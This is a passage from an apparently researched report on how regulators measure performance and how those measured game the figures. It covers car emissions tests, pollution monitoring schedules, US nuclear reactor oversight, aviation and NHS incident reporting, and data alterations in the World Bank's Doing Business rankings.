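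The records are still incomplete. Díaz and colleagues had data for 41 per cent of the combustion cars registered in 2021 but only 13 per cent of those registered in 2023. Manufacturers also pass on much of the data themselves. From 29 November 2026 new models must send their readings wirelessly, which will provide data from more cars sooner, but the readings go to the manufacturer first.

The meters have not yet changed what manufacturers gain from a low laboratory figure, because the legal targets still depend only on official values. Between 2018 and 2023, average official emissions from new cars fell by 28 per cent, while estimated average emissions on the road fell by 15 per cent. Almost all of the reduction on the road came from sales of electric cars, and cars with combustion engines improved by just 1 per cent. EU law requires the European Commission to assess by 2026 whether it can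 use the meter data to adjust each manufacturer's results from 2030. With that adjustment, a manufacturer whose gap between laboratory and road emissions grew would face a correspondingly stricter target, so reductions achieved only in the laboratory would no longer help it.

Plug-in hybrids can run on a battery or on fuel, so their official emissions figures depend heavily on regulators' untested assumption about how often drivers use the battery. Suppose a car emits 150 grams per kilometre on petrol and none on its battery. If the formula assumes that the car covers 80 per cent of its distance on electricity, its official figure is 30 grams per kilometre. But if its owner rarely plugs it in and the true share is 20 per cent, it emits 120 grams per kilometre.

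Díaz and colleagues found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted, on average, about five times as much CO2 as their official figure. The EU corrected the formula for that figure in 2025 and plans another correction for 2027. newmobility.news' *ICCT PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (2026) reports that a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections. Because better data are available, part of the dispute is now about the rules for using the test's results rather than the test itself.

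### Why surprise matters

An accurate monitor can give a misleading picture if people know when it is running. Under the US Clean Air Act, some monitors take a reading only once every six days, on a public schedule. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) uses satellite data to show that the air was significantly worse on the other five days. The difference came from short-lived reductions in pollution on monitored days, especially when a city was at risk of exceeding the limit. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on those days, which suggests that local governments contributed to the reductions.

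Suppose that a city's pollution is 60 on a normal day and 30 on a day when its factories close, and that the city can afford to close them one day in six. If it knows the schedule, it closes them on the monitored days:

| | Average reading | True average |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring on known days | 30 | 55 |
| Same number of days, chosen at random and unannounced | about 55 | 55 |

The second programme takes no more readings than the first, but to get its average reading down to 30, the city would have to close its factories every day, as the limit was meant to make it do.

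Surprise tests work only if the party being measured cannot cancel them. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* examines whether American local governments skip readings when they expect bad air. One monitor in Jersey City collected 33 per cent fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. If a regulator ignores missing readings, a city can avoid recording bad air by skipping them, so the regulator needs to treat missing readings as suspicious, particularly on days with bad air.

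Varying the location of a test is harder than varying its date, because a station that moves every month cannot show whether the air in one neighbourhood has improved over ten years. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping the fixed stations and checking them against satellites and mobile monitors. Europe similarly uses a repeatable laboratory test to compare car models, and uses road data to check whether the laboratory figures still reflect emissions on the road.

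## Colour-coded safety indicators for US nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also checks one source of evidence against another. Since April 2000, it has used its Reactor Oversight Process to judge commercial reactors on both the figures that plants report and its own inspectors' findings. Bad results from either source bring more inspections.

Under the previous system, the NRC assessed each plant every 12 to 24 months, and senior managers kept a "watch list" of plants that needed more attention. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes that system as subjective and inconsistent between regions, with no clear response to known problems. Dresden, a plant in Illinois, was on the watch list for eight of the system's last ten years, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), an advocacy group.

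### From colours to inspections

The NRC divides safety into seven areas, called cornerstones. Four concern the reactor: preventing events that could start an accident, keeping backup systems ready, keeping the barriers around the fuel intact, and preparing for emergencies. Two cover radiation exposure among workers and the public, and the seventh covers security. Every quarter, plants submit indicators for these areas, such as leakage from the cooling system or the reliability of warning sirens. Reporting is formally voluntary, but every plant takes part.

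Each indicator is rated green, white, yellow or red. The NRC's *ROP Framework* defines green as performance within the expected range. White means performance is outside that range, but the plant still meets the aims of the cornerstone. Yellow means a minimal reduction in the safety margin, and red means a significant one.

Inspectors' findings have the same four colours, based on how much a fault adds to the risk of an accident or weakens the plant's defences. A green finding is still a fault, such as a worker without the proper radiation detector, whereas a green indicator means no fault.

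NRC then looks up its response in a table called the Action Matrix. GAO gives the version in force in 2006, in which "white" or "yellow" can refer to either an indicator or a finding:

| Column | Results | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All green | Baseline inspections only |
| 2 | One white, or two in different cornerstones | Extra inspection of the cause and the repair |
| 3 | Two whites in one cornerstone, any three whites, or one yellow | Broader extra inspection |
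| 4 | Two whites or one yellow in one cornerstone for five quarters, several yellows, or one red | Most intensive inspection and an improvement plan |
| 5 | Unacceptable safety margin | Order to change, suspend or end operations |

Officials can depart from the table in rare cases. They did so at the Salem and Hope Creek site in New Jersey because they thought the standard responses were inadequate for the problems they had found in how staff and managers treated safety.

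### One indicator from event to response

Nuclear engineers call a sudden shutdown a scram. Safety systems can trigger one automatically, or an operator can do it by hand. NRC counts unplanned scrams that happen while a reactor is critical, which means that it is sustaining a chain reaction. NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000) sets out the calculation, which covers the previous four quarters:

value = (unplanned shutdowns / critical hours) × 7,000

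The indicator is the number of shutdowns per 7,000 critical hours. A reactor that is available about 80 per cent of the time runs for that long in a year, so the value is roughly the number of shutdowns in a normal year. NRC shows no value for a reactor with fewer than 2,400 critical hours, because a single shutdown could then turn the indicator white. One shutdown in 2,400 hours gives a value of 2.9, so the limit for white must be about 3.

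Suppose a reactor runs for 2,000 hours every quarter and had one unplanned shutdown in the first quarter and none in the second:

| Quarter | Shutdowns in the quarter | Shutdowns in the last four quarters | Value | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 1 | – | – | – |
| Fourth | 1 | 3 | 2.6 | Green |
| Fifth | 2 | 4 | 3.5 | White |
| Sixth | 0 | 4 | 3.5 | White |
| Seventh | 0 | 3 | 2.6 | Green |

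In the fifth quarter the plant moves to the second column, and inspectors from the regional office check whether it has found and dealt with the cause of the shutdowns. By the seventh quarter the indicator is green again. A white inspection finding lasts longer, because NRC counts it for at least four quarters even if the plant repairs the fault at once. NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process* lists a real example from 2016, when a white indicator in the same cornerstone put the Salem 2 reactor in the second column.

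### Shutdowns that operators ought to make

When something goes wrong, an operator's safest option may be to shut the reactor down manually. In 2000 some industry representatives warned that counting manual shutdowns could discourage operators from making them. The NRC's notices about the dispute cite no case of this happening, but the agency took the concern seriously enough to test an alternative.

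The industry proposed an indicator that did not mention scrams. It would count any unplanned shutdown that took no more than 15 minutes and was a response to abnormal conditions, whatever method the operators used. Volunteer plants reported both the scram indicator and the proposed one for six months, and the two recorded the same eight shutdowns. But NRC staff reviewed all 92 scrams the industry had reported in 2000 and found 13 that plants would probably not have reported under the new definition. A simple clarification would have captured six of these, but nobody found a simple wording that would capture the other seven.

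The alternative did not remove the worry either, because a quick manual shutdown would still count against the plant. NRC (2002) therefore kept the existing indicator. The trial did improve a related indicator, which counts shutdowns in which the reactor also loses its normal means of removing heat. Based on past accident research, the volunteer plants should have had about 2.4 such events in six months. They reported none under the old definition and two under a revised one, so NRC adopted the revision.

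The high limit probably protects operators' judgment more than any change of wording could. One or two shutdowns in a normal year leave a reactor green, so an operator has little reason to avoid the first. After three, another could turn the reactor white, and the pressure to avoid a shutdown that the industry described becomes more plausible.

### Indicators that are nearly always green

The NRC used industry data to set the green limits so that about 5 per cent of plants would fall outside each one. The GAO found that only 156 of more than 30,000 indicator reports between 2001 and 2005 were outside green, or about 0.5 per cent. All 156 were white, and 46 of the 103 plants had no white indicators.

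The average number of non-green indicators per year was 86 per cent lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014, according to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* lists 90 of the 95 reactors in the top category for 2025 and the other five in the second.

Industry officials told GAO that so many green indicators showed the plants were running well. Several managers said they often acted long before an indicator reached its limit, which a regulator would want as long as the action improves the plant and not just the indicator. Other evidence supports the view that the plants were running well. The yearly number of accident precursors, which are events or equipment faults that could have led towards an accident, has fallen by about 60 per cent since 2000, and NRC has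 used fairly constant criteria to identify them. Scrams since 2020 have been about half as frequent as in the first five years, despite a slight recent rise. Some reactors have closed, but NRC found essentially the same trends per reactor.

A more worrying interpretation is that the indicators no longer distinguish good plants from bad ones. By 2006 there were already concerns that they had helped identify poor performers early less than the NRC had hoped. Between 2001 and 2005, plants reported no yellow or red indicators, while inspectors issued seven yellow findings and five red ones. This is partly because inspectors look at things no indicator covers. For example, one yellow finding concerned a plant where more than half of the operator crews had failed their annual examination.

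Both readings can be true. If every plant improves and the limits stay the same, an indicator can still work as an alarm but can no longer show which plant is weakest. The NRC could tighten the limits until 5 per cent of plants were outside them again. But a plant's indicator could then turn white without the plant becoming less safe, and the change would create a ratchet effect.

### What inspectors found and missed

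The NRC gives inspection findings the same standing as indicators because the indicators cover only selected parts of a plant's work and the plants supply the figures themselves. At one plant, the indicator for the emergency warning system had always been green, but inspectors noted that the system did not always work. In the 2005 financial year, inspectors spent an average of 77 hours a week at each plant, nearly three-quarters of it on baseline inspections, which every plant receives regardless of its colour ratings.

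Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, showed that indicators and routine inspections can both fail. In March 2002, extensive corrosion was discovered there, including a pineapple-sized cavity in the head of the reactor vessel, one of the barriers that keep radioactive material in. NRC issued a red finding only after the discovery. GAO concluded that NRC had no effective way of spotting early signs of declining safety. It also found that NRC had used incomplete and faulty risk calculations when deciding whether the plant could delay a shutdown for inspection.

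NRC responded by paying more attention to safety culture, meaning the habits that determine whether an organisation takes safety problems seriously. From 2006 inspectors looked more closely for causes such as poor decisions or a failure to correct known problems, and NRC could ask a plant with repeated problems of this kind to have its culture evaluated. Some in the industry objected that this brought back the subjectivity the new system was supposed to remove. In GAO's data, all five plants that had reached the fourth column had a recurring problem of this kind before or during their time there. This makes a link plausible, but some of the problems may have appeared only after a plant reached that column, so it is unclear how often they would have given a warning.

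Routine inspections also have a modest record of finding serious faults before they become apparent. NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025) examined 84 non-green findings from 2015 to 2024. About two-thirds became apparent on their own or were found by following up events, through reactive inspections or in resident inspectors' yearly checks on selected problems. The rest came from inspections of security, emergency preparedness and radiation safety.

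### Fewer inspections from 2026

A 2024 law directed NRC to make its inspections more efficient, and an executive order in May 2025 directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens on plants. The staff originally planned to develop new indicators with wider coverage before deciding how much inspection was still necessary in the areas those indicators left out. They soon dropped the idea of a wholesale revision, partly because the industry pointed out that NRC could already see the relevant plant data, but they still proposed cutting inspections.

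The commissioners approved most of the plan in March 2026. The staff estimate that the plan reduces baseline inspection at a typical site by 38 per cent, from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) cut engineering inspections further than the staff had proposed, with a team inspection every three years instead of every year. But the commissioners kept a separate team inspection of how plants find and correct their own problems, which the staff had wanted to fold into other work.

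The NRC is also abolishing its separate procedure for verifying the indicators, and inspectors will check the figures during other inspections. The staff argued that the procedure had found very few errors, and that few of those had changed a plant's column. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because plants may have reported accurately because they expected someone to check.

Inspectors will also record a fault as a green finding only if it had an actual impact, such as disabling safety equipment. Plants must still correct faults that only reduced the safety margin, but these will no longer count as green findings, so the number of green findings will probably fall even if nothing changes at the plants. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that by 2028 plants will lead their own mock-attack security drills while the NRC observes.

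The commissioners also changed the Action Matrix in January 2026. Under their decision, again titled *Staff Requirements*, it no longer counts white findings that a plant identified itself, although inspectors will still check the repair. The staff hoped this would encourage plants to look for problems, and estimated that it would have applied to about a fifth of white findings in the previous decade. The change follows some of the same reasoning as confidential reporting schemes, which protect people who come forward.

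By 2025, three whites in the same cornerstone put a plant in the third column, where two had once been enough. The commissioners decided that no number of whites alone would put a plant there. No plant had got there that way since 2015, so the staff expected little practical effect. *Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045* called this change premature. He argued that if self-identified findings no longer counted, the remaining whites might be a better sign of a plant in trouble, and the old limit might be about right.

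NRC justifies these cuts partly by the fall in non-green findings and indicators, but cutting inspections will itself tend to reduce findings. The staff acknowledged that hidden faults might go unnoticed and early signs of decline might take longer to find. Counts of scrams and accident precursors depend less on how hard inspectors look, so they should be more useful when NRC reviews the changes, which it aims to do by December 2028. The commissioners have said they could adjust the inspection programme again if safety declines significantly.

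### Graded responses and compulsory inspections

A plant that goes from green to white gets an extra inspection, but usually no fine. The NRC generally keeps fines for offences such as deliberate misreporting or punishing workers who raise safety concerns. Admitting a white result therefore has fairly mild consequences, while lying about it risks a fine. In the English star ratings, by contrast, a difference of one percentage point could drop an ambulance service to zero stars.

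The NRC could use the first step often because it is small. Between 2001 and 2005 it placed 79 of the 103 plants under extra oversight at some point, but only five reached the fourth column and none reached the fifth. A regulator that can only respond drastically, as under a simple ban on AI training above some threshold, has more reason to hesitate.

Officials told GAO that companies go to great lengths to contest a white finding, the first level above green. Most results are green, so a single white finding can place a plant among the worst quarter in the industry. At the plants GAO visited, NRC took between 24 and more than 200 days to settle a finding's colour. Plants fixed the immediate fault in the meantime, but the extra inspection, which might have uncovered related problems, was delayed.

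The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process* credits the system with rating reactors every three months and obliging NRC to act on the results. But the group complained in 2011 that nearly a fifth of reactors had spent at least 40 per cent of the previous decade in what it called NRC's "penalty box". It thought the process was too slow to get problems corrected. It is hard to establish how much the process has improved safety, because NRC introduced it at every plant at once and companies were upgrading equipment and maintenance over the same years.

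Compulsory inspections limited what a plant could gain from reporting a misleadingly good figure. A false green rating might spare the plant an extra inspection, but at least two resident inspectors would still be on site and could check the equipment it covered.

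## Confidential incident reporting in aviation and health care

When something goes wrong in flight, often only the crew know about it, whereas nuclear inspectors can examine a plant's equipment themselves. An aviation regulator that wants to learn from mistakes before they kill anyone therefore needs the people who made them to report them. Since 1976, American aviation has encouraged such reports by keeping reporters' names secret and sparing many of them a penalty. This arrangement is a safe harbour, a legal promise that nobody will use a report made in good faith to punish the person who made it. Hospitals later set up reporting systems based partly on the aviation model. They collect far more reports but have had more trouble learning from them.

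### Why NASA receives the reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain as it approached Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic clearance and descended too soon. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountaintop. This was a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The crew's airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

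Near misses are often more useful to study than crashes. They are more frequent, and the crew survive to explain them, as NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* points out. Even when a pilot survives a crash, the consequences of admitting an error may be so serious that investigators never get a full account.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, started a reporting programme in 1975, with little success. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the agency recognised that people would not trust a programme run by the body that could punish them. It therefore asked NASA, which employed researchers on human error and had no power over anyone's licence, to receive the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. The FAA helps fund it but does not learn who submitted a report, except in cases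 involving crimes or accidents.

### From report to alert

Anyone involved in flying can send a report, including controllers, mechanics and drone operators. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how reports are processed. Two analysts read each report within five working days. They combine reports about the same event, choose which ones need fuller analysis, and may phone a reporter to clarify a point. NASA then date-stamps the strip of the form that has the reporter's name and contact details and returns it as proof of filing, without keeping a copy. The analysts delete anything else that could identify the people involved, enter the coded report in a public database and destroy the original. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) records no breach of confidentiality since NASA began running the system.

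If a report describes a fixable hazard, such as a faulty navigation aid or a confusing procedure, the analysts send an anonymous alert to whoever is responsible. They issue a bulletin for urgent problems and a notice for lesser ones. NASA discusses some of these problems with the FAA in a monthly call, but it can't order anyone to act. In 2023, NASA sent Los Angeles airport an alert about a taxiway. The airport replied that the area met the standards, but it would enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge so that pilots would not mistake the area for one in use. After another alert, an FAA office found that two charts disagreed about the direction of a holding pattern and arranged a correction.

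When ASRS began, it received about 400 reports a month. In June 2026 it received 11,992, nearly half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots, and issued 35 alerts, according to NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026). Linda Connell told InvestigateWest, when she was its director, that ASRS's funding had been flat since 1997 while the number of reports broke records. Analysts read every report, but less than 20 per cent of reports reach the database, according to FAA's *Business Rules*.

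### What the immunity covers

AIN's *NASA clarifies its aviation safety reporting system* (2007) distinguishes two kinds of protection. Under use immunity, the FAA will not use a report, or anything derived from it, as evidence against the people it describes. Under transactional immunity, the FAA will waive the penalty for a violation even if it learns of the violation from another source.

A pilot flying up the California coast called controllers at least four times and got no answer, according to the pilot's account in NASA's August 2026 newsletter. The pilot descended to pass beneath the controlled airspace around Monterey, but strayed half a mile into it for about a minute. If controllers had noticed, the FAA could have ruled that the pilot broke the rules. But it would not have fined the pilot or suspended the pilot's licence, provided the mistake was inadvertent, the pilot sent NASA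 a report within 10 days, and the FAA had found no other violation by the pilot in the previous five years. People may file as many reports as they like, but the five-year condition limits how often they can avoid a penalty.

The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or cases that show a lack of competence. NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents with the names included. Crime reports go to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accident reports go to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents.

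### Why the count does not measure the danger

FAA warns database users that they should not generally rely on the reports to judge how common a problem is or whether it is growing. It recommends using the reports to find hazards for further analysis. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* adds that NASA does not verify the reports. Flight recorders show that even senior pilots misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence.

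A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows what share of events people report, and the share varies from group to group. Connell, in *Aviation Safety Incident Reporting*, explains that air traffic controllers reported less than pilots because they faced different disciplinary measures and had less to gain from the immunity. Cabin crew had no form of their own until 1997. The number of incidents in the database with a report from cabin crew then rose from 61 in 1997 to 388 in 1998, and a change in cabin safety is unlikely to explain so large an increase.

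People may also be more likely to report some events than others. Business Jet Traveler's *Nothing Mysterious About This Drone Report* describes 50 drone reports that NASA published, 42 per cent of which concerned near collisions. Near collisions are frightening, so they probably make up a larger share of the reports than of all drone incidents.

The number of reports depends on three quantities, and an official sees only their product:

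reports = events × share noticed × share of noticed events reported

Suppose an agency receives 100 reports one year and 150 the next. Any of these changes would produce the same rise:

| | Events | Share noticed | Share of those reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 50% | 20% | 100 |
| More harm | 1,500 | 50% | 20% | 150 |
| Better detection | 1,000 | 75% | 20% | 150 |
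| More candour | 1,000 | 50% | 30% | 150 |
| Less harm, much more candour | 750 | 50% | 40% | 150 |

In the last row, safety has improved by a quarter while the count has gone up by half.

A count also has to be divided by the amount of activity to give a rate. ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39 per cent. The pandemic had grounded much of the world's air traffic, so the fall is no evidence that flying had become safer. Dividing by the number of flights would correct for the drop in traffic, but it would not show whether people had become more willing to report.

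This leaves a lot of room for flattering interpretations. When the number of reports surged in 2023, NASA called it a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. In 2026 ACSF, a safety body for charter aviation, said that reports of aircraft coming too close had fallen in its own voluntary programme while air traffic grew. It took this as a sign of better safety rather than less reporting. Either interpretation may be right, but people who read every rise as candour and every fall as safety will never treat a change in the count as bad news. The New York Times was more careful when near misses in NASA's database had more than doubled in a decade. In a passage quoted by Shostack + Friends Blog's *Airline Close Calls*, it said it was unclear whether safety had worsened or reporting had increased.

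NASA tried to measure incident rates by surveying pilots about the incidents they had experienced, much as victim surveys do for crime. The results were unreliable for measuring rates or trends either, according to *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009). A survey needs a sound design as well as independence from the people it checks.

Flight recorders are a better source than incident reports for some purposes. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) notes that airlines can collect recorder data from every flight by a properly equipped aircraft, whether or not the crew noticed or admitted a problem. Unlike a written report, though, recorder data can't show what the pilot was trying to do. The council also cautions that nobody had shown that changes in the incident rate predict changes in the fatal accident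 rate, so even a perfect count of incidents would be an uncertain guide to the risk of a fatal accident.

### Candour and missed harm in hospitals

The NHS in England began collecting incident reports nationally in 2003, through the National Reporting and Learning System. In its last years the system received more than two million reports a year, about as many as ASRS had received in its whole history. In 2024 the NHS finished replacing it with Learn from Patient Safety Events, which makes it easier for staff outside hospitals to report and also accepts examples of good care.

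NHS staff who report a mistake have less protection than pilots. They usually report through their own hospital's software, so their managers can see the report before it reaches the national database, which does not receive staff names. NASA (2021) lists independence from the employer, as well as from the regulator, among the principles of ASRS. NHS staff who report also get no waiver of penalties like the one the FAA offers.

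Hospitals differ in how much their staff report, and the NHS has long told them that a high rate is usually a good sign. The main evidence is *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data in acute hospitals* (Hutchinson, Young and colleagues, 2009), which compared English hospitals' reporting rates with other data on them. Hospitals with higher rates had better safety culture results in the national staff survey and better risk management ratings from the body that handled negligence claims. Falls also made up a smaller share of their reports. This suggests that their staff were reporting more of the other kinds of incident, which are easier to overlook or conceal.

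But the researchers found no apparent link between reporting rates and death rates. A high reporting rate therefore looks like a sign of candour, but it doesn't show that patients are safer. If hospitals competed on the rate, it would probably stop being a good sign of candour, because a manager can raise it quickly by asking staff to report every trivial mishap.

Reviews of patients' records show that even a working reporting system misses many incidents. *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents in an NHS hospital* (Sari, Sheldon and colleagues, 2007) compared staff reports with a review of the notes from 1,006 admissions to a large English hospital. The two sources together revealed 324 incidents, of which staff had reported 54, or 17 per cent. In 110 admissions an incident had harmed the patient, and the reporting system had picked up only six of these.

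Reviewers missed 21 incidents that staff had reported. But staff reported only six of the 110 cases of harm, so the recorded total would have doubled if they had reported 12.

Reporting in American hospitals was little better. In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US health department found that staff had reported about 14 per cent of the events that harmed a sample of Medicare patients. In most of the unreported cases, staff had not realised they were supposed to report the event, so fear only partly explains the low rate.

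### Targets for fewer reports

A manager who has to halve the number of reports can prevent half the incidents, which is difficult, or discourage half the people who would have reported them. In the example above, the count falls from 100 to 50 if people report 10 per cent of the events they notice instead of 20, and the agency then learns of about half as many hazards. This is more harmful than most of the gaming described so far, such as falsifying ambulance times, because it not only corrupts a statistic but also withholds information that someone needed to fix the problem.

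An official quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation said that in some countries, pilots and controllers could all lose their jobs if two aircraft came too close together. Control centres in those countries will probably report none of these events, however many occur.

Employers have run into the same problem with workplace injuries. Some pay bonuses to teams with no recorded injuries. Suppose each of 20 workers will receive £200 if nobody reports an injury this quarter. If one worker reports a sprained wrist, the team loses £4,000, including £3,800 that would have gone to colleagues. Those colleagues therefore have a reason to discourage reports, even if the employer threatens no one.

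Pransky, Snyder and colleagues (1999), in *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace*, surveyed workers at industrial plants whose managers were aiming for no reported injuries. Fewer than 5 per cent had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but 30 per cent had lost time from work or had their duties restricted because of one. Workers gave fear of reprisal as one reason for not reporting, and some thought that pain was a normal part of the job. The researchers concluded that safety incentives had an indirect but significant effect on reporting, though a case study like this cannot show how much of the gap the incentives caused. The GAO reviewed safety incentive schemes in 2012 and found little research on their effects, although several experts told it that rewards for low injury rates could discourage reporting.

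### Protection and accountability

The obvious objection to a safe harbour is that it lets people escape punishment. A pilot who breaks a rule and endangers passengers may keep a clean licence by filing a report, and the FAA concedes in its own notes that some people report to minimise their culpability. Patients and bereaved families have a similar complaint about medicine, because they want to know who was responsible and can't find out from a confidential system.

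Aviation keeps reports collected for learning separate from enforcement. The FAA can still investigate the same event using radar data or a controller's complaint, and accident investigators take over when people die. By promising not to use the reports for enforcement, the FAA gives up less evidence than it appears to, because many of these reports would not exist without that promise.

This reply is weaker for a near miss that only the pilot knows about, because the FAA then has no other evidence and a careless pilot may never face consequences. Supporters of the system accept this because the hazard would otherwise go unreported. It is easier to accept when the protection covers honest mistakes by individuals, as it does here, than when an organisation might use it to protect a deliberate decision. The same distinction matters for proposals to give AI companies a safe harbour.

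The NHS has moved towards a similar separation. In 2017 England set up a national body to investigate safety problems in health care without assigning blame. Since October 2023 the law has generally prevented the body from disclosing what witnesses tell it, unless the High Court orders otherwise. The police, professional regulators and courts can still gather their own evidence about the same event.

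### When reports changed practice

Carl Macrae, who has studied how airlines investigate their own incidents, argues in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that health care copied the wrong part of aviation's system. He says airlines use reports mainly to decide what to investigate, and specialists then work out with the people involved what went wrong and what to change. Hospitals focused on collecting reports, often treating a larger number as an achievement in itself, and gave much less attention to investigating the incidents.

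The American inspector general's figures support him. Of 293 events that had harmed patients, staff reported 40, hospitals investigated 28, and five led to a change in policy or practice. Better reporting alone would not have helped much, since 35 of the 40 reported events led to no such change.

NASA credits ASRS with contributing to several changes in how crews fly. These include the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activity during critical phases of flight, and the practice of training crews to question one another's decisions. This is NASA's own account, and NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented. Smaller cases are easier to verify. At Los Angeles, an expert recognised a specific hazard and told the airport, which had the authority and money to repaint the taxiway. The airport also replied, so NASA could tell people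 who wrote in later that earlier reports had achieved something.

Reports seem to achieve less when the remedy is expensive or no single body can provide it. In the August 2026 newsletter, a controller near New York described a small aircraft crossing the path of a jet on its final approach to Teterboro Airport. The small aircraft was flying legally in airspace where its pilot did not have to talk to controllers, so fixing the problem meant redrawing the airspace or changing the rules for using it. The controller wrote that controllers "have been screaming about this for years".

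The FAA also keeps its own database of near collisions in the air. The database already held 30 reports from around Reagan National Airport in Washington, many of them involving military aircraft, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near the airport in January 2025, killing 67 people, according to NPR's *FAA data shows 30 near misses at Reagan Airport* (2025). The repeated presence of military aircraft was a good reason to re-examine the helicopter routes, even though 30 voluntary reports cannot give the probability of a collision. Acting on those reports required an investigator with access to the flight data and an agency willing to move the routes.

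## Country rankings: Doing Business and indexes of AI governance

Each indicator discussed so far measures one thing, such as hospital waits or near misses in the air. International bodies also judge whole governments, often with a composite index, a single score built by weighting and adding several indicators. One of the most influential was the World Bank's Doing Business, which ranked about 190 countries by how easy their rules made it to run a small or medium-sized company. The Bank ended it in 2021, after 17 editions, because Bank staff had altered the data. Several organisations now publish similar indexes of how well governments and companies manage AI.

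### Ranking countries with an imaginary firm

The World Bank asked experts in every country about the same imaginary firm, so that their answers would differ only where the rules differed. For the tax questions, the firm made ceramic flower pots, employed 60 people and was in its second year of operation in the country's largest business city. More than 15,000 lawyers, accountants, officials and other specialists took part. They estimated, for example, how many days a firm would need to register if it followed every rule.

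Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues (2021), in *Doing Business*, an outside review that the Bank commissioned, describe how it turned the answers into a rank. It converted each of 41 measures to a scale from 0 for the worst performance to 100 for the best:

score = 100 × (worst − result) / (worst − best)

Doing Business averaged each country's 41 scores into ten topic scores, averaged those with equal weight, and ranked countries on the overall score. If firms spend 50 hours a year on tax paperwork in the best country and 550 in the worst, a country that cuts its figure from 300 hours to 250 raises its score on that measure from 50 to 60. Paperwork time is one of four measures in the tax topic, so the topic score rises by 2.5 points and the overall score by 0.25.

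Even a quarter of a point could change a country's rank, because many countries in the middle of the ranking had nearly the same total. In the 2018 edition, a rise of less than one point moved China up seven places. The totals also relied on answers from a small number of experts. Each topic had more than seven experts per country on average, but only one or two in 14 per cent of cases.

The Bank also had to decide which results were good. Faster registration helps firms without harming anyone, but a lower tax rate also leaves less money for roads and schools. The Bank compromised by giving full marks to any country whose total tax rate was 26.1 per cent or less, so cutting the rate further did not improve its score.

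### Reforms on paper and in practice

Governments cared about their Doing Business rank because newspapers reported it, politicians campaigned on it and many readers took it as a guide for foreign investors, although it covered only domestic firms. The World Bank's evaluators counted 681 Bank lending projects that used Doing Business as a justification, a goal or a benchmark. These projects were worth $15.5 billion. Colombia, Rwanda and several other countries set up reform committees that reported to the president and based their work on the indicators. The ranking covered company registries, courts, tax offices and customs, which report to different ministries, so a central unit was well placed to see where a country could gain points.

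The ranking motivated governments. *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, by the Bank's in-house Independent Evaluation Group, credits reform indicators with a "powerful motivational effect", especially when they produce country rankings. Saudi Arabia climbed 30 places to 62nd in the 2020 edition, according to Taiwan News. Saudi Arabia was already second on the Bank staff's draft list of most-improved countries before they altered its data.

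There is much less evidence that these reforms helped businesses. The Bank cited academic papers to support nine of its topics, but most showed only that countries with better scores also had better outcomes, such as less corruption. Only one examined whether changes in the score were associated with changes in the outcome. Two Bank economists, Miriam Bruhn and David McKenzie, reviewed a decade of reforms that made it easier for very small firms to register and found that most added few formal firms, if any.

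The Bank separately surveyed owners and managers of real firms. Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared the two sources and found almost no correlation across countries between the Doing Business figure for the time needed to start a business and the time firms reported. The two surveys asked slightly different questions, so some disagreement was likely. But a correlation near zero means a government could greatly shorten the official procedure without firms noticing.

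Alfaro and colleagues also heard that some governments made easy technical changes only to rise in the rankings, and that others rejected sound advice from the Bank's own experts because it conflicted with the index's emphasis on deregulation. The evaluators concluded that the Bank should avoid using such indicators as explicit goals in its projects.

### Altered data for four countries

In June 2020 staff reported irregularities in two editions. The Bank's board later hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out who was responsible. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, describe changes to four countries' data:

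| Country | Edition | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | Better results on starting a business, legal rights in lending, and taxes | 78th instead of 85th |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | An extra point for legal rights and less time to comply with a new sales tax | Overtook Jordan as the most improved country |
| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | A matching change, because its tax system was similar | Rank unchanged |
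| Azerbaijan | 2020 | Reforms on three topics left out | Fell off the list of most improved countries |

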